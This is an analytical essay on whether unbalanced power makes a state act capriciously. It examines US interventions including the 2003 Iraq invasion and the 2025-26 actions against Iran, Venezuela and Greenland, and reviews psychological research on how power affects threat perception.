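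Not every measure suggests that a state without rivals does as it pleases. Holmes reports that more than three-quarters of American interventions before 1990 were unilateral, compared with 57.7 per cent since. The decline need not mean that Washington feared other states' reactions. *Why seek international organisation approval under unipolarity?*, a study based on interviews with senior policymakers, finds that heading off soft balancing is not the main reason American leaders seek approval from the United Nations or NATO.

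### Iran, Venezuela and Greenland

The dataset stops in 2019, before three cases that seem to fit the word "capricious" well. On 22 June 2025 American aircraft bombed three Iranian nuclear sites, joining a campaign that Israel had begun nine days earlier. Iran fired missiles at an American base in Qatar, and a ceasefire followed within two days. But at the end of February 2026 the United States and Israel began a much larger war against Iran. Weak public support did not prevent it. The Ideas Letter's *Power without Ideology* reports that only 41 per cent of Americans supported the war when it began, whereas earlier wars had usually started with fairly high support.

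On 3 January 2026 American forces attacked Caracas, seized Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, and flew him to New York to face drug charges. His vice-president, Delcy Rodríguez, took over the government. Venezuela had no way to punish the United States.

The same month, President Donald Trump renewed his demand that Denmark, a NATO ally, give up Greenland. He refused at first to rule out force and threatened tariffs on eight European countries that had backed Denmark. European governments discussed retaliation, and American share prices fell sharply. On 21 January Trump said he would not use force, and later that day dropped the tariff threat, citing the outline of an agreement reached with NATO's secretary general. Greenland remained Danish. Truman had offered to buy the island in 1946, then settled for military bases there. Since the American interest was old and American forces already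 had a base there in 2026, a new military danger does not easily explain the threat against an ally.

Greenland also shows that an external check does not have to be military. Denmark could not have defended the island, but Europe and the financial markets could make taking it expensive. Iran and Venezuela had no comparable protection.

### Other explanations

The United States fought its deadliest wars since 1945 while the Soviet Union was there to check it. The Korean and Vietnam wars each killed several times as many American soldiers as the wars in Afghanistan and Iraq combined, and together they killed millions of Koreans and Vietnamese. The Cato chapter sensibly argues that Soviet power kept the United States out of Eastern Europe and, together with China, discouraged escalation in Korea and Vietnam, but did little to stop interventions in most of the Third World. The communist threat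 also led some governments to invite American troops in. Losing a rival therefore removed some limits on American force and also some reasons for using it. The increase in interventions after 1990 suggests that the first effect was larger, at least for their number, though probably not for the number of people killed.

Monteiro explains the wars after 1990 without relying on caprice. In a bipolar world, a small state at odds with one superpower can turn to the other, and the dispute becomes a confrontation between the two, which both have reason to contain. With only one superpower, the small state has nobody to turn to. Some small states will test the superpower with minor challenges, or arm because they can't be sure what it intends, and it may then fight them even if it only wants to keep things as they are. On this account, even a steady, predictable superpower would fight many small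 wars. The account explains the 1991 war with Iraq, which followed Iraq's invasion of Kuwait, better than Waltz's mechanism does, but it explains Bosnia much worse.

The Cato chapter's own explanation is threat inflation, or talk that exaggerates danger. Power allows leaders to pursue ambitious goals abroad. They present those goals as matters of national safety because danger sells a policy better than anything else. The armed services, defence companies and members of Congress all gain from high spending, while taxpayers each lose too little to organise against it. In this account, these interests outlast the danger that created them, which can explain why military activity did not fall after the Soviet Union collapsed. The account explains particular choices less well, since Powell, who led the armed services until 1993, argued against intervening in Bosnia. It also implies a constant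 bias towards activity, which does not fit the retreat from Africa in 1994.

The chapter argues that safety allows a state to act capriciously, but that whether it does depends on its institutions and beliefs, a point Waltz leaves vague. After 1945, Germany and Japan developed laws and habits that made them reluctant to fight, and had they held American power, they might have used it differently. If so, the American record is weaker evidence than Waltz supposed of how any unchecked state would act.

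Trump's personality, which many people would treat as the whole explanation for the events of 2025 and 2026, can't account for the longer pattern of intervention. His predecessors did not threaten Denmark, but interventions were already more frequent in the 1990s, under presidents of both parties. Trump has also behaved differently towards countries able to hurt the United States. In April 2025 he raised tariffs on China to 145 per cent, then cut them to 30 within weeks, after China had restricted exports of the rare-earth metals that American factories need. His personality may explain what he wanted, but the other side's ability to retaliate seems to have affected what he did.

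The mechanism has the most trouble explaining why these cases came while China was growing stronger. In 2023 Toft and Kushi predicted that China's rise should make Washington more cautious, since an intervention could end in a confrontation with another superpower. They allowed that the United States might instead become more assertive to keep its position, and the next three years look more like that. Gvalia and Lebanidze (2026), in *The Unipolar Delusion*, argue that American officials have accepted the return of great-power competition but still act as if nobody could challenge them. Such a delay fits the Cato chapter's argument that institutions formed in a period of safety change slowly.

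Geography is a simpler explanation. China could inflict very heavy losses on the United States in a war over Taiwan, but it did not send forces to defend Venezuela or Iran, though it had bought oil from both. A rival that can protect only its own neighbourhood leaves weak states elsewhere about as exposed as they were in the 1990s. Competition may even have been a motive, since Trump justified his demand for Greenland by pointing to Russian and Chinese ships. If he meant it, the Greenland campaign was a badly judged response to a threat, not an example of how a state acts when it faces none.

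## The 2003 invasion of Iraq as a test

On 20 March 2003 the United States and Britain invaded Iraq, and they took Baghdad within three weeks. Saddam Hussein, Iraq's ruler, had seized Kuwait in 1990 and lost it to an American-led coalition the next year. The United States had contained him since then with sanctions, air patrols and a large force in the Gulf. President George W. Bush argued that containment had failed, because Iraq had chemical and biological weapons, was trying to build nuclear ones and might pass them to terrorists. Many critics of American foreign policy see the war as the clearest proof that unbalanced power is dangerous.

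### What Waltz's argument leads one to expect

If Waltz was right about how a state without rivals behaves, its government should have chosen a war like this for domestic or ideological reasons, without being compelled by danger. It should have acted over its allies' objections, and it should have been able to go ahead only because no other state could stop it.

The Vietnam War had the first three features, although the United States then had a rival. Waltz opposed the war as needless, anticommunism drove the policy, and Britain and France refused to send troops. An unwise war by any strong country may share these features, so only the fourth can tie the Iraq war to the lack of a rival.

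### How much danger there was

In September 2002 the Bush administration published a National Security Strategy that claimed a right to act against threats before they had fully formed. Many governments already accepted that a state may strike first when an attack is imminent. Bush extended this right to attacks that might be years away, which amounted to a doctrine of preventive war. *The Case Against a War with Iraq*, published by Foreign Policy In Focus, described the invasion as the doctrine's first test. The administration also promised to keep American forces strong enough to dissuade any rival from trying to match them, which in effect meant keeping power unbalanced.

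Officials estimated that Iraq was years away from a nuclear weapon. *Why did the United States Invade Iraq in 2003* (Butt, 2019) cites a secret assessment from February 2002 that Iraq would need at least five years to make a nuclear device and two more to make a warhead, even if it escaped sanctions. That September, the American National Intelligence Council thought Iraq was unlikely to produce enough material for a deliverable weapon before the second half of the decade. United Nations inspectors returned in November 2002. By the following March they had made more than 700 visits to over 500 sites and found no sign that Iraq had revived its nuclear programme.

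The Iraq Survey Group, which the American government sent to look for the weapons after the invasion, reported in 2004 that Iraq had destroyed its chemical stockpile and ended its nuclear programme in 1991. It also found that Saddam had hoped to resume work on weapons once sanctions ended. The Senate Intelligence Committee concluded that the American intelligence agencies' evidence did not justify most of the main judgments in their pre-war estimate. Sir John Chilcot's official British inquiry found in 2016 that Saddam had posed no imminent threat and that Britain had joined the invasion before exhausting the peaceful options.

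A government has to act on what it believes at the time, so these later findings can't settle whether fear compelled the war. But the case against invading did not depend on Iraq being unarmed. The Cato Institute's *One Last Time*, written shortly before the invasion, accepted that Saddam controlled "some dangerous weapons" and still opposed the war, partly because Iraq had no long-range missiles, bombers or naval forces that could attack the United States directly. Given what officials knew in March 2003, the United States had time to try something else.

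### Who could have stopped it

In November 2002 the Security Council voted unanimously to give Iraq a final chance to disarm. The following February the United States, Britain and Spain proposed a second resolution that would have cleared the way for war. France threatened to veto it, and Germany and Russia also opposed it. Scholars often call this campaign soft balancing. The sponsors withdrew their draft on 17 March, and the invasion began three days later.

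Only some allies opposed the invasion, and they could complicate it but not prevent it. According to an essay in The New York Review of Books, Britain, Spain and Italy sided with Washington while France, Germany and Belgium resisted, and Eastern European governments gave in to heavy American pressure. Turkey's parliament refused to let American troops cross its territory to open a northern front, so the army sent them through Kuwait. When it seemed that the British parliament might refuse to join the war, Donald Rumsfeld, the American defence secretary, said publicly that the United States could manage without British troops.

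Congress could have blocked the invasion, but in October 2002 it authorised the use of force by 296 votes to 133 in the House of Representatives and 77 to 23 in the Senate. Waltz had doubted that Congress held the country in check, and this vote supports his view more strongly than the narrow 1991 vote to authorise the Gulf War.

A comparison with North Korea gives stronger evidence that Iraq's weakness mattered. Bush had put both countries in his "axis of evil". In October 2002 American officials confronted North Korea about a secret uranium enrichment programme, and within three months it had expelled inspectors and announced its withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Its nuclear programme was well ahead of Iraq's, but its artillery could bombard Seoul and it was allied with China. The administration chose diplomacy with North Korea. That same winter, under the same doctrine,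 it invaded Iraq, which could not retaliate with comparable force at the outset.

Josef Joffe (2006), a German editor sympathetic to the United States, made a similar argument about the Soviet Union in *Uberpower*. He doubted that the United States would have fought either of its wars with Iraq if Soviet power had been intact, because Iraq lay too close to Soviet territory. The first war fits this argument awkwardly, because the Soviet Union still existed in January 1991 and had voted in the Security Council to authorise force. By then it was too weak, and too eager for good relations with the West, to protect Iraq, so a weakened rival may help a small state little more than no rival at all.

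### What realists argued at the time

On 26 September 2002, thirty-three scholars of international relations, including Waltz, Mearsheimer and Walt, published an advertisement in the *New York Times* titled *War with Iraq Is Not in America's National Interest* (Art, Betts and colleagues, 2002). They agreed that Saddam was a tyrant who had defied the United Nations, but argued that the United States should use force only when it served the national interest. They said it should contain Iraq, be ready to invade if Iraq threatened to attack, and concentrate on defeating al-Qaeda. According to Minnesota Daily's *Scholars, professors question Bush's military action policy*, they also warned that a war would take resources from the campaign against al-Qaeda and increase anti-Americanism.

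Mearsheimer and Walt (2003), in *An Unnecessary War*, argued from Saddam's record that he could be deterred, while advocates of the war held that he was too reckless. He was brutal and he miscalculated, but he responded to threats. He had used poison gas on Iranians and Kurds, who could not reply in kind, but not on American or Israeli targets in 1991, when he could expect devastating retaliation. Nuclear weapons, they argued, would not have let him blackmail the United States, which could destroy him. Giving one to terrorists would have been nearly as dangerous for him, since he could not be sure of escaping detection. Condoleezza Rice, Bush's national security adviser, had made a similar point in 2000, when she wrote that such states could not use these weapons without bringing about their own destruction. *Keeping Saddam Hussein in a Box* (Mearsheimer and Walt 2003), a newspaper article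 published shortly before the invasion, described the choice as one between containment and preventive war. Walt later dismissed faulty intelligence as an excuse. In a passage quoted in The American Conservative's *The Madness of “Preventive” War*, he says it was "always an unnecessary war", because Saddam could not have used such weapons without facing retaliation.

The signatories judged the war well, but their advertisement does not mention unbalanced power. They argued that a sensible government would not invade, and that argument does not predict what an unchecked government will do. Mearsheimer writes in *Hans Morgenthau and the Iraq war* that nearly all American realists opposed the invasion, with Henry Kissinger the exception. That is true only if one leaves out the officials who planned it, whom some scholars also regard as realists.

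The signatories' warnings about cost also proved largely accurate. The administration expected to spend about $50 billion, according to the political scientist David Lake, whom Butt cites. By 2014 Congress had provided more than $800 billion. About 4,500 American soldiers died, and violence killed well over 100,000 Iraqi civilians before the American withdrawal in 2011. Christopher Layne, another realist critic, points to a study, finished a month before the invasion, in which two US Army War College analysts warned that most Iraqis would distrust American motives. Joffe thought Iran had gained the most, because the United States had removed Iran's worst enemy and then tied itself down in Iraq.

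In 2015 the surviving signatories bought another advertisement, *The Iran Nuclear Agreement Is in America's National Interest*, warning that rejecting the agreement would put the United States on a path to another costly war. Trump abandoned the agreement in 2018 and first bombed Iran's nuclear sites in 2025.

### Fear after 9/11

The historian Joseph Stieb (2023), in *Why Did the United States Invade Iraq*, sorts explanations of the war into two schools. The security school holds that Bush mainly wanted to protect Americans from Iraqi weapons and terrorists. The hegemony school holds that he wanted to preserve and extend American dominance.

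*Known Unknowns* (Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro, 2014) gives the most rigorous version of the security explanation. A country that acquires nuclear weapons becomes much harder to coerce. Its rival can't see exactly how far the work has gone, and the country can't credibly promise never to resume it, which is known as a commitment problem. If the harm from a war now would be small compared with the expected loss of power later, attacking can be rational even on doubtful evidence, and it can turn out to have been a mistake. Butt, who disputes this account, reports that Debs and Monteiro took preventing a nuclear Iraq to be the main American motive.

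The timing suggests that American dominance alone does not explain the invasion. Bush did not invade Iraq in his first months in office, when the United States was just as dominant. In September 2001 al-Qaeda killed nearly 3,000 people, and within weeks someone was posting anthrax to politicians and journalists. Vice-President Dick Cheney, whose staff had already been studying biological weapons, reportedly decided that the government must treat even a one per cent chance of terrorists getting such weapons as a certainty. Saddam had used gas and hidden weapons programmes before, so officials could have sincerely feared him.

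Butt's main objection is that the administration showed little interest in finding out whether the danger was real. It never requested a full intelligence estimate of Iraq's weapons, and the agencies produced one in the autumn of 2002 only because members of Congress demanded it. Inspectors begged for leads but got few. Between December 2002 and March 2003, the administration rejected Iraqi offers, made through intermediaries, to let American troops or FBI agents search the country. Colin Powell, by then secretary of state, warned Bush in August 2002 that the United Nations might solve the problem, "in which case there's no war". In July 2002 the head of British intelligence privately told his government that Washington was fixing "the intelligence and facts" around the policy.

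Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. Butt relies partly on interviews with anonymous officials, who had reason to distance themselves from a failed war. The Senate committee found no evidence that officials had pressed analysts to change their judgments. Iraq also began to cooperate only when a large army was gathering on its border, and Bush could not keep that army there forever. An American government that feared Iraq might have expected Saddam to expel the inspectors once the army went home. But this was a reason to keep up the pressure, and it hardly explains why the administration was so uninterested in what the inspectors were finding. Butt accepts that nobody can yet rule out that the administration sincerely feared Iraqi weapons.

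### A show of strength

Butt's own explanation begins with southern Africa in 1878. Sir Henry Bartle Frere, the British high commissioner, wanted a war with the Zulu kingdom because he believed only victory in battle would teach the region not to question British authority. Butt calls this a "performative war", one that a dominant state fights for its effect on an audience. Such a state depends on others believing that defying it is hopeless. In Butt's account, fewer than two dozen men damaged that belief on 11 September 2001. Defeating Afghanistan could not restore it because Afghanistan was too weak, whereas Saddam had been defying the United States for a decade. No concession by Iraq would have been enough, because the United States stood to benefit from the fighting itself.

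This explains the rebuffed offers, and some private records support it. On the evening of the attacks, Rumsfeld said that the United States needed to bomb something besides Afghanistan to prove it was "big and strong". Douglas Feith, a senior official under him, suggested hitting a target unconnected with al-Qaeda, such as Iraq. In a memorandum to Bush at the end of September, Rumsfeld proposed new governments in Afghanistan and "another key State (or two)".

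In the same memorandum, though, Rumsfeld explained that the aim was to make other governments stop supporting terrorists. He wanted to frighten them so that Americans would be safer. The motive for the demonstration could equally have been security or dominance, so the documents do not separate Stieb's two schools as clearly as Butt supposes. The documents also come mostly from a few Pentagon officials, while the decision was Bush's. Lake doubts that a demonstration alone could have been worth $50 billion, especially after American victories in the Gulf and Afghanistan. Butt replies that Lake only asserts this.

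Whatever its motive, the demonstration depended on a belief about how other states respond to power. *Prof Discredits Iraq War* (The Cornell Daily Sun, 2007) reports that Mearsheimer told an audience the administration expected other governments to bandwagon once they saw American force used. Libya gave up its weapons programmes in December 2003, which supporters of the war counted as a success. But Walt (2005), in *In the National Interest*, observed that Iran and North Korea had become more resistant to American pressure and more interested in deterring an attack. North Korea tested a nuclear device in 2006.

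### Liberal ideas or American primacy

Waltz expected a state without rivals to follow its internal impulses, and many realists think the impulse in this case was a liberal wish to spread democracy. Deudney and Ikenberry (2017), in *Realism, Liberalism and the Iraq War*, instead trace the war to a different realist tradition, which holds that order comes from concentrated power. Cheney, Rumsfeld and Paul Wolfowitz, Rumsfeld's deputy, had all worked for a strategy of American primacy in the previous decade. In 1992, when Cheney was defence secretary, Wolfowitz's office wrote a secret planning paper that set the goal of preventing any new rival from emerging. All three men had urged Saddam's overthrow long before 2003, and none of them had shown much concern about the lack of democracy in the friendly Gulf monarchies. On this account, democracy was mainly a way to maintain public support for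 the war and to organise Iraq afterwards.

Patrick Porter, a British realist, replied that liberal ideas were central from the start. In *Iraq: A Liberal War After All* (2018) he argues that the planners meant to transform the region, and that liberalism combined with a superpower's means makes the United States prone to reckless wars. Some of the chronology supports him. Butt says that the administration stressed democracy only once the war had begun, but Bush said in a speech three weeks before the invasion that a free Iraq would inspire other countries in the region. In 1998 Congress had made it official American policy to remove Saddam and replace him with a democratic government.

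Liberal ideas alone cannot explain the war, because people who shared them disagreed about it. One reviewer in ISSF's *Roundtable 13-7 on The False Promise of Liberal Order*, a discussion of a later book by Porter, objects that most American liberals backed the war while most European liberals opposed it. Deudney and Ikenberry claim that most liberal internationalists opposed it. In Congress, most Democratic senators voted for the war and most House Democrats voted against it. If the reviewer is right about the Atlantic divide, the difference may have been that American liberals had an army able to act on their beliefs. That would fit Waltz's argument, though Tony Blair, a liberal prime minister of a much weaker country, was just as convinced.

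The answer also affects how well "capricious" fits. A war to spread democracy to a distant country is roughly what Waltz had in mind, whereas a war to preserve primacy follows a steady purpose that officials had written down eleven years earlier. That looks more like Mearsheimer's picture of states that never think they have enough power. Unbalanced power would have harmed others in either case, but only a war to spread democracy would support Waltz's explanation of why.

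### Fear that grows with power

Robert Jervis, who signed the 2002 statement, spent much of his career studying the psychology of foreign policy. He thought the administration sincerely feared Iraqi weapons, and he also argued that a dominant state's fears tend to grow with its power. As its interests spread, trouble almost anywhere seems to threaten them, and it fears change because its present position is so good. Robert Kagan, who supported the war, made a related point in 2002 when he wrote that a man in a forest with only a knife may decide to tolerate a dangerous bear, but a man with a rifle will probably hunt it.

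If Jervis is right, the security school's evidence does less damage to Waltz than it seems to. American officials may have truly feared Iraq, but they could treat a remote danger as intolerable partly because they had the means to remove it. Turkey, like Iraq's other neighbours, was far more exposed to Saddam, yet it refused to let the invasion start from its soil. But almost any war by a strong state can be made to fit this argument, and the attacks of 2001 would also have frightened a much weaker government.

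### A permissive condition

In *Man, the State, and War* (1959), Waltz distinguished the causes that make a war possible from those that make somebody start it. Anarchy is a permissive condition. Wars happen partly because nothing prevents them, but anarchy doesn't give anyone a motive to start one.

Unbalanced power was almost certainly a permissive condition of the invasion, but it cannot have been the whole cause. The United States was just as dominant throughout the 1990s, when it bombed Iraq several times but did not invade. The attacks of 2001 explain why policy changed, and Deudney and Ikenberry find the war hard to imagine without them. The motive probably combined fear with a wish to reassert American strength, and the surviving documents do not show exactly how much each contributed.

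One war cannot show how often unchecked power leads to such choices, and critics picked this one because it went badly, which makes it a poor sample. Waltz's general theory would also have been consistent with a decision not to invade, so the invasion can give it only modest support. The invasion is much stronger evidence for the narrower claim that nobody outside the United States could stop an American president who had made up his mind.

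A different president might well have decided not to invade. Brent Scowcroft, who had been national security adviser to Bush's father, publicly doubted the case for war in August 2002, and Falk and Krieger (2002) credit him in *War on Iraq* with finally starting a national debate. Al Gore, who had narrowly lost the presidency to Bush in 2000, spoke against the administration's plans that September. But the Clinton administration, in which Gore served, had bombed Iraq in 1998, and Senators Hillary Clinton and John Kerry, who both later ran for president, voted to authorise force. Authorising force to put pressure on Saddam is different, though, from insisting on an invasion after he has let the inspectors in. Gore would probably have threatened Iraq after 2001, but he would not have had Cheney, Rumsfeld and Wolfowitz urging him to reject a peaceful outcome.

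Later presidents had the same freedom to act and used it differently. Barack Obama, who had opposed the invasion as a state legislator, drew back from bombing Syria in 2013, and War on the Rocks' *A Failure of Ideas* attributes this largely to fear of repeating Iraq. Donald Trump campaigned in 2016 as a critic of the Iraq war and went to war with Iran in 2026.

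## What power does to the people who hold it

Waltz appealed to the American founders' belief that people misuse power if nothing checks them, but he offered no psychological evidence for it. Psychologists have looked for such evidence since the 1970s. Caleb Pomeroy, a political scientist at the University of Toronto, has extended their research to international relations. He concluded that people who feel their country is strong tend to see more danger abroad, which fits poorly with Waltz's view.

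### The Stanford prison experiment

Pomeroy's *The Psychology of Power* (2021) traces the first wave of this research to the atrocities of the Second World War and to Lord Acton's saying that power corrupts. The most famous study from that wave is the Stanford prison experiment. In August 1971 the psychologist Philip Zimbardo randomly assigned about two dozen young men to be guards or prisoners in a mock prison in a Stanford basement. Some guards humiliated the prisoners, several prisoners seemed to break down, and Zimbardo ended the planned two-week study after six days. Popular accounts still cite it as proof that ordinary people turn cruel once they control others.

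The Stanford prison experiment is weak evidence that power makes people cruel. In 2019 Thibault Le Texier, a French researcher who worked through the study's archive, published evidence that Zimbardo told the guards beforehand what sort of atmosphere he wanted, and that the student who played the warden pressed a reluctant guard to be tougher. The guards may have been obeying the experimenters, or acting a part they thought the experimenters wanted to see. Zimbardo had no comparison group of uncoached guards, and even with coaching only some of the guards were cruel.

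### Approach and inhibition

In 2003 Dacher Keltner, Deborah Gruenfeld and Cameron Anderson proposed a more precise account, the approach-inhibition theory of power. It starts from the idea that two brain systems regulate much of human behaviour. The approach system moves people towards rewards, while the inhibition system acts like an alarm, making them stop, worry and look around. Keltner and his colleagues argued that having power activates the approach system and lacking it activates the inhibition system.

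Psychologists in this tradition define power as control over resources that other people value, such as their pay. This control makes a person feel able to influence others, and that feeling changes how the person thinks. An executive depends little on any one employee, so she can rely on first impressions, stereotypes and hunches while she concentrates on what she wants. The employee depends on her, so he studies her carefully and thinks before he speaks. In Pomeroy's 2021 summary of the theory, the powerful attend to opportunities and the powerless to threats. His later results contradict the claim about threats.

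Experimenters can produce a sense of power fairly easily. They may ask some participants to recall a time when they had power and others a time when they had none, assign roles, or give one side in a negotiation a better alternative if the talks fail. Other researchers measure the feeling by asking people in a questionnaire how much they agree with statements such as "I can get others to do what I want". In 2008 Joe Magee and Adam Galinsky thought it remarkable that the different ways of manipulating power all produced the same basic effects.

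### What survived replication

That confidence came before anyone had repeated many of the experiments on a large scale. In a much-cited experiment on seeing things from another person's side, reported in *Power and Perspectives Not Taken*, Galinsky, Magee and colleagues (2006) had students recall having or lacking power and then draw a capital E on their own foreheads. The letter could read correctly either to the student or to somebody facing them. About a third of the students who had recalled having power drew it for themselves, against about an eighth of those who had recalled lacking it. There were only 57 students, so the result depended on a handful of people. In two further experiments, high-power participants were worse at allowing for other people not having the information they had.

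Calin-Jageman and Kasprzyk (2017), in *Direct and Conceptual Replications of Galinsky Et Al. (2006) Experiment 1*, repeated the forehead test in person and ran a version online with American and British participants. Only the online American sample leaned the predicted way. The odds ratio across all samples was 0.85 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.55 to 1.33), where 1 would mean that power made no difference. The original students' answers correspond to an odds ratio of more than 3. Many Labs 3, which repeated well-known experiments in many university participant pools, also tested whether power reduces perspective-taking. FORRT's *Power and Perspectives Not Taken*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists that attempt as a failure.

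Another striking effect shrank in the same way. In 2012 Burgmer and Englich reported that a feeling of power improved people's golf putting and darts by about 0.7 standard deviations, which is large for psychology. But the confidence interval for golf ran from 0.03 to 1.38, so the true effect could have been almost zero or very large. Later replications with several hundred people found little or no effect.

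Lammers, Galinsky and colleagues attribute some of the inconsistency to the recall method. They argue that the exercise works when the memory comes easily, but that people who struggle to recall having power may end up feeling less powerful. This is plausible, but researchers could use it to excuse almost any failure unless they measure how easily people remember.

The laboratory work most relevant to foreign policy is about distrust. Inesi, Gruenfeld and Anderson found that people randomly given power trusted others less, and Mooijman and colleagues found in nine studies that this distrust made powerful people more willing to punish others as a deterrent. Neither result fits the original theory, which predicted that power would make people less alert to threats. Given how the perspective-taking result fared, both also need independent replication before anyone relies on them much.

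### Feeling strong and feeling threatened

Pomeroy (2025), in *The Damocles Delusion*, applies this idea to states. He argues that officials who feel their country is stronger than another rely more on gut feeling and prior belief, and that gut feeling tends to exaggerate danger in international politics. He calls the resulting threat perception "inflated", meaning higher than standard theories would expect but not necessarily irrational.

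His central experiments use the same story. In July 2021 he asked 880 adults in Beijing to imagine leading a country whose neighbour would have its first nuclear bomb within six months. All read that there was a 10 per cent chance the neighbour would eventually use it against them. Some read that their country was much more powerful and that an attack on the nuclear sites would have a 90 per cent chance of success. Others read that the two countries were about equally powerful and that an attack would have a 10 per cent chance of success. In May 2024 he ran a longer version with 1,434 American adults and added a group whose country was much weaker and had a 5 per cent chance of success. Two smaller experiments tested whether rising power has the same effect and whether hurried thinking increases fear.

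| Participants | Comparison | Effect on perceived threat |
|---|---|---|
| 880 adults in Beijing, 2021 | Much stronger than the neighbour, against equal | +0.25 on a scale from 0 to 10 |
| 1,434 American adults, 2024 | Much stronger than the neighbour, against much weaker | +0.24 on a seven-point scale |
| 269 American adults, 2021 | Told that American power had risen, against declined | +0.33 on a seven-point scale |
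| 984 American adults, 2023 | Asked to answer within 20 seconds, against no limit | +0.23 on a seven-point scale |

These effects are small. In the Chinese experiment, the treatment raised support for attacking the neighbour by 0.26 points, while a typical difference in participants' existing hawkishness was associated with a difference about four times as large. Pomeroy (2024) notes in the *Supplementary Appendix* that all these groups were convenience samples, and more than half of the participants in the two main experiments had degrees. But the effects are all in the same direction, the opposite of what standard theory would lead us to expect.

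The gut-feeling explanation is less well supported than the finding itself. In the American experiment, Pomeroy took three answers as signs of intuitive thinking: a preference for risky military action now over losses later, a sense of urgency, and confidence in one's own judgment. But participants told that they were much stronger had also read that an attack would succeed nine times out of ten. If a failed attack leaves the danger as it was, a strike with those odds cuts a 10 per cent risk to about 1 per cent, while a strike with a 5 per cent chance of success cuts it only to 9.5 per cent. Somebody reasoning carefully would also prefer to act now in the first case. The same reasoning could also explain the rise of 1.21 points, on a ten-point scale, in support for attacking.

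Pomeroy asked his Chinese participants beforehand whether other countries often had aggressive intentions towards China, and he reports that power raised the sense of threat most among those who thought so. The ratings in the appendix make this hard to accept. If high scores on that question mean suspicion, then suspicious participants in the evenly matched group saw the neighbour as less threatening than trusting participants did, and power only narrowed that gap. If high scores mean trust, the ratings make more sense, but then power raised the sense of threat most among trusting participants, which is the opposite of his claim.

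The design also leaves out deterrence, the usual reason for thinking that strength makes a country safe. Pomeroy fixed the chance of attack at 10 per cent for everyone, which was a reasonable way to isolate the effect of feeling powerful. But this means he measured how people judge a given danger, not whether strong countries face fewer dangers. Rousseau and Garcia-Retamero, whom he cites, randomly varied information about military strength and found that the stronger side perceived less military threat. Tomz and Weeks found that the military balance made no difference to support for aggression, and Tingley's experiments on rising and declining power gave mixed results. With so few experiments and such different designs, nobody can yet say which result is typical.

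### Russian elites and American documents

Pomeroy then looked for the same pattern among people closer to power. He used interviews that researchers conducted in 2020 with 245 members of the Russian elite in Moscow, including officials, legislators, officers, journalists and businesspeople. He scored each person on how much they thought Russia's influence and military strength had grown. The odds of calling the United States a threat roughly doubled with each unit on his scale. People who scored higher also rated NATO's expansion as more dangerous and Ukraine as more hostile, by 0.18 points each on five-point scales.

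He controlled for membership of United Russia, the ruling party, for military service and for the belief that Russian interests extend beyond its borders. People who held that belief tended to be more afraid of the United States and NATO but less concerned about Ukraine, so a simple widening of interests does not explain the pattern. A shared source of opinion might explain it. Two of the three questions about Russian strength asked what had changed since Vladimir Putin first became president, and someone who trusted state television could have learned from it both that Russia had recovered and that the West was hostile. Party membership is only a rough guide to that trust.

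For the United States, Pomeroy studied more than 142 million words from 300 Cold War volumes of the *Foreign Relations of the United States*, the State Department's published record of internal documents. He used word embeddings, a statistical method that places words close together if they tend to appear in similar contexts. Words for American strength lay closer to words about a hostile Soviet Union than words for American weakness did. The gap was 0.081 on a scale from −1 to 1. It was 0.079 for China and 0.061 for the Viet Cong, the communist insurgents in South Vietnam. When he mixed in words such as "feel" and "instinct" to hold intuitive language constant, the gaps shrank by nearly a third.

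Pomeroy gives an example from March 1970, when President Nixon told the National Security Council that the United States was the strongest nation in the world. At the same meeting, a senior defence official listed Soviet weapons that might threaten American missiles, bombers and cities. But an official assessing Soviet missiles has to write about capabilities, strength and threats whatever he feels, so these words may appear together because of the subject. The archive does show that officials talked about danger and strength together in private, where they were not trying to win over voters, though he acknowledges that they may still have been competing for budgets.

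The journal published an erratum to *The Damocles Delusion* on 22 May 2025. The online article gives the same figures for the Chinese and American experiments as the copy that circulated before the correction.

In earlier work, Pomeroy made a similar argument about willingness to use force. He found in five surveys in the United States, China and Russia that a sense of national power was associated with hawkish attitudes, and that it mattered more than personality or moral outlook. Because hawks might simply like to think that their country is strong, he also ran an experiment on the American public that changed how powerful participants thought the country was. The sense of power accounted for 64 per cent of the experiment's effect on hawkishness, whereas hawkishness accounted for only 5.5 per cent of its effect on the sense of power. Even people with dovish leanings became more hawkish.

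### Two routes to excess

Waltz's explanation of capricious policy depends on his claim that stronger states enjoy "wider margins of safety", which let their governments be careless. In Pomeroy's account, the officials of powerful states are anxious. Both scholars would expect a dominant state to intervene too often. But Waltz would expect its officials to discuss a distant quarrel mainly in terms of ideals, elections and prestige, while Pomeroy would expect them to discuss it as a danger to the country.

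The two accounts are compatible up to a point, because a country can be safe while its leaders are afraid. Power might make officials see too many threats, and the lack of a strong opponent might then let them act on their mistakes without much punishment. The invasion of Iraq fits this combination fairly well, since officials seem to have feared a country that could do little to hurt the United States. Somalia and Rwanda do not fit, and neither does Colin Powell's 1991 joke that he was running out of enemies, made when American power had seldom been greater.

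Pomeroy's findings also apply to states whose power is checked. The American officials in his documents felt both strong and threatened at a time when the Soviet Union could have destroyed their cities. If power has this effect, it had it in a balanced world too, and unbalanced power would at most make the effect worse. He worries most that the United States and China could both feel superior, because each would then overestimate the danger from the other. A new counterweight would therefore ease the problem Waltz describes, but powerful states might still exaggerate the threats they face.

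Weak states pose another problem for Waltz, who expects them to worry about the strongest state whatever its record. Pomeroy suggests that leaders of weaker states may balance too little because the world does not look very dangerous to them. In his American experiment, participants whose country was much weaker than its neighbour were less inclined to think the neighbour hostile than those whose country was much stronger. If real governments behave that way, fear of the strong will produce opposition less dependably than Waltz assumed. A partial answer may be that weak governments watch a dominant state carefully without assuming the worst of it, since the psychologist Susan Fiske found that people pay close attention to those who control their outcomes.

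### From individuals to governments

Laboratory studies of power mostly concern one person's control over another, while Waltz's argument concerns one state's strength compared with others. A leader can have the first kind of power without the second, as when the dictator of a poor country has enormous personal power but may know that his army is weak. If personal power is what distorts judgment, the research supports the founders' case for checks inside a country, but it gives no special reason to fear the strongest country. Only studies that vary national power, as Pomeroy's do, bear directly on the claim about states.

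Pomeroy sees little reason to think the effects disappear inside a government. Officials identify with their state and feel its strength as their own, and research he cites by Kertzer and colleagues found that hawkish biases persist in groups. Leaders also differ from randomly chosen participants. People with dominant personalities seek power more often, and others are more willing to give it to them because their confidence looks like competence. This would tend to fill the top posts of both strong and weak states with assertive people.

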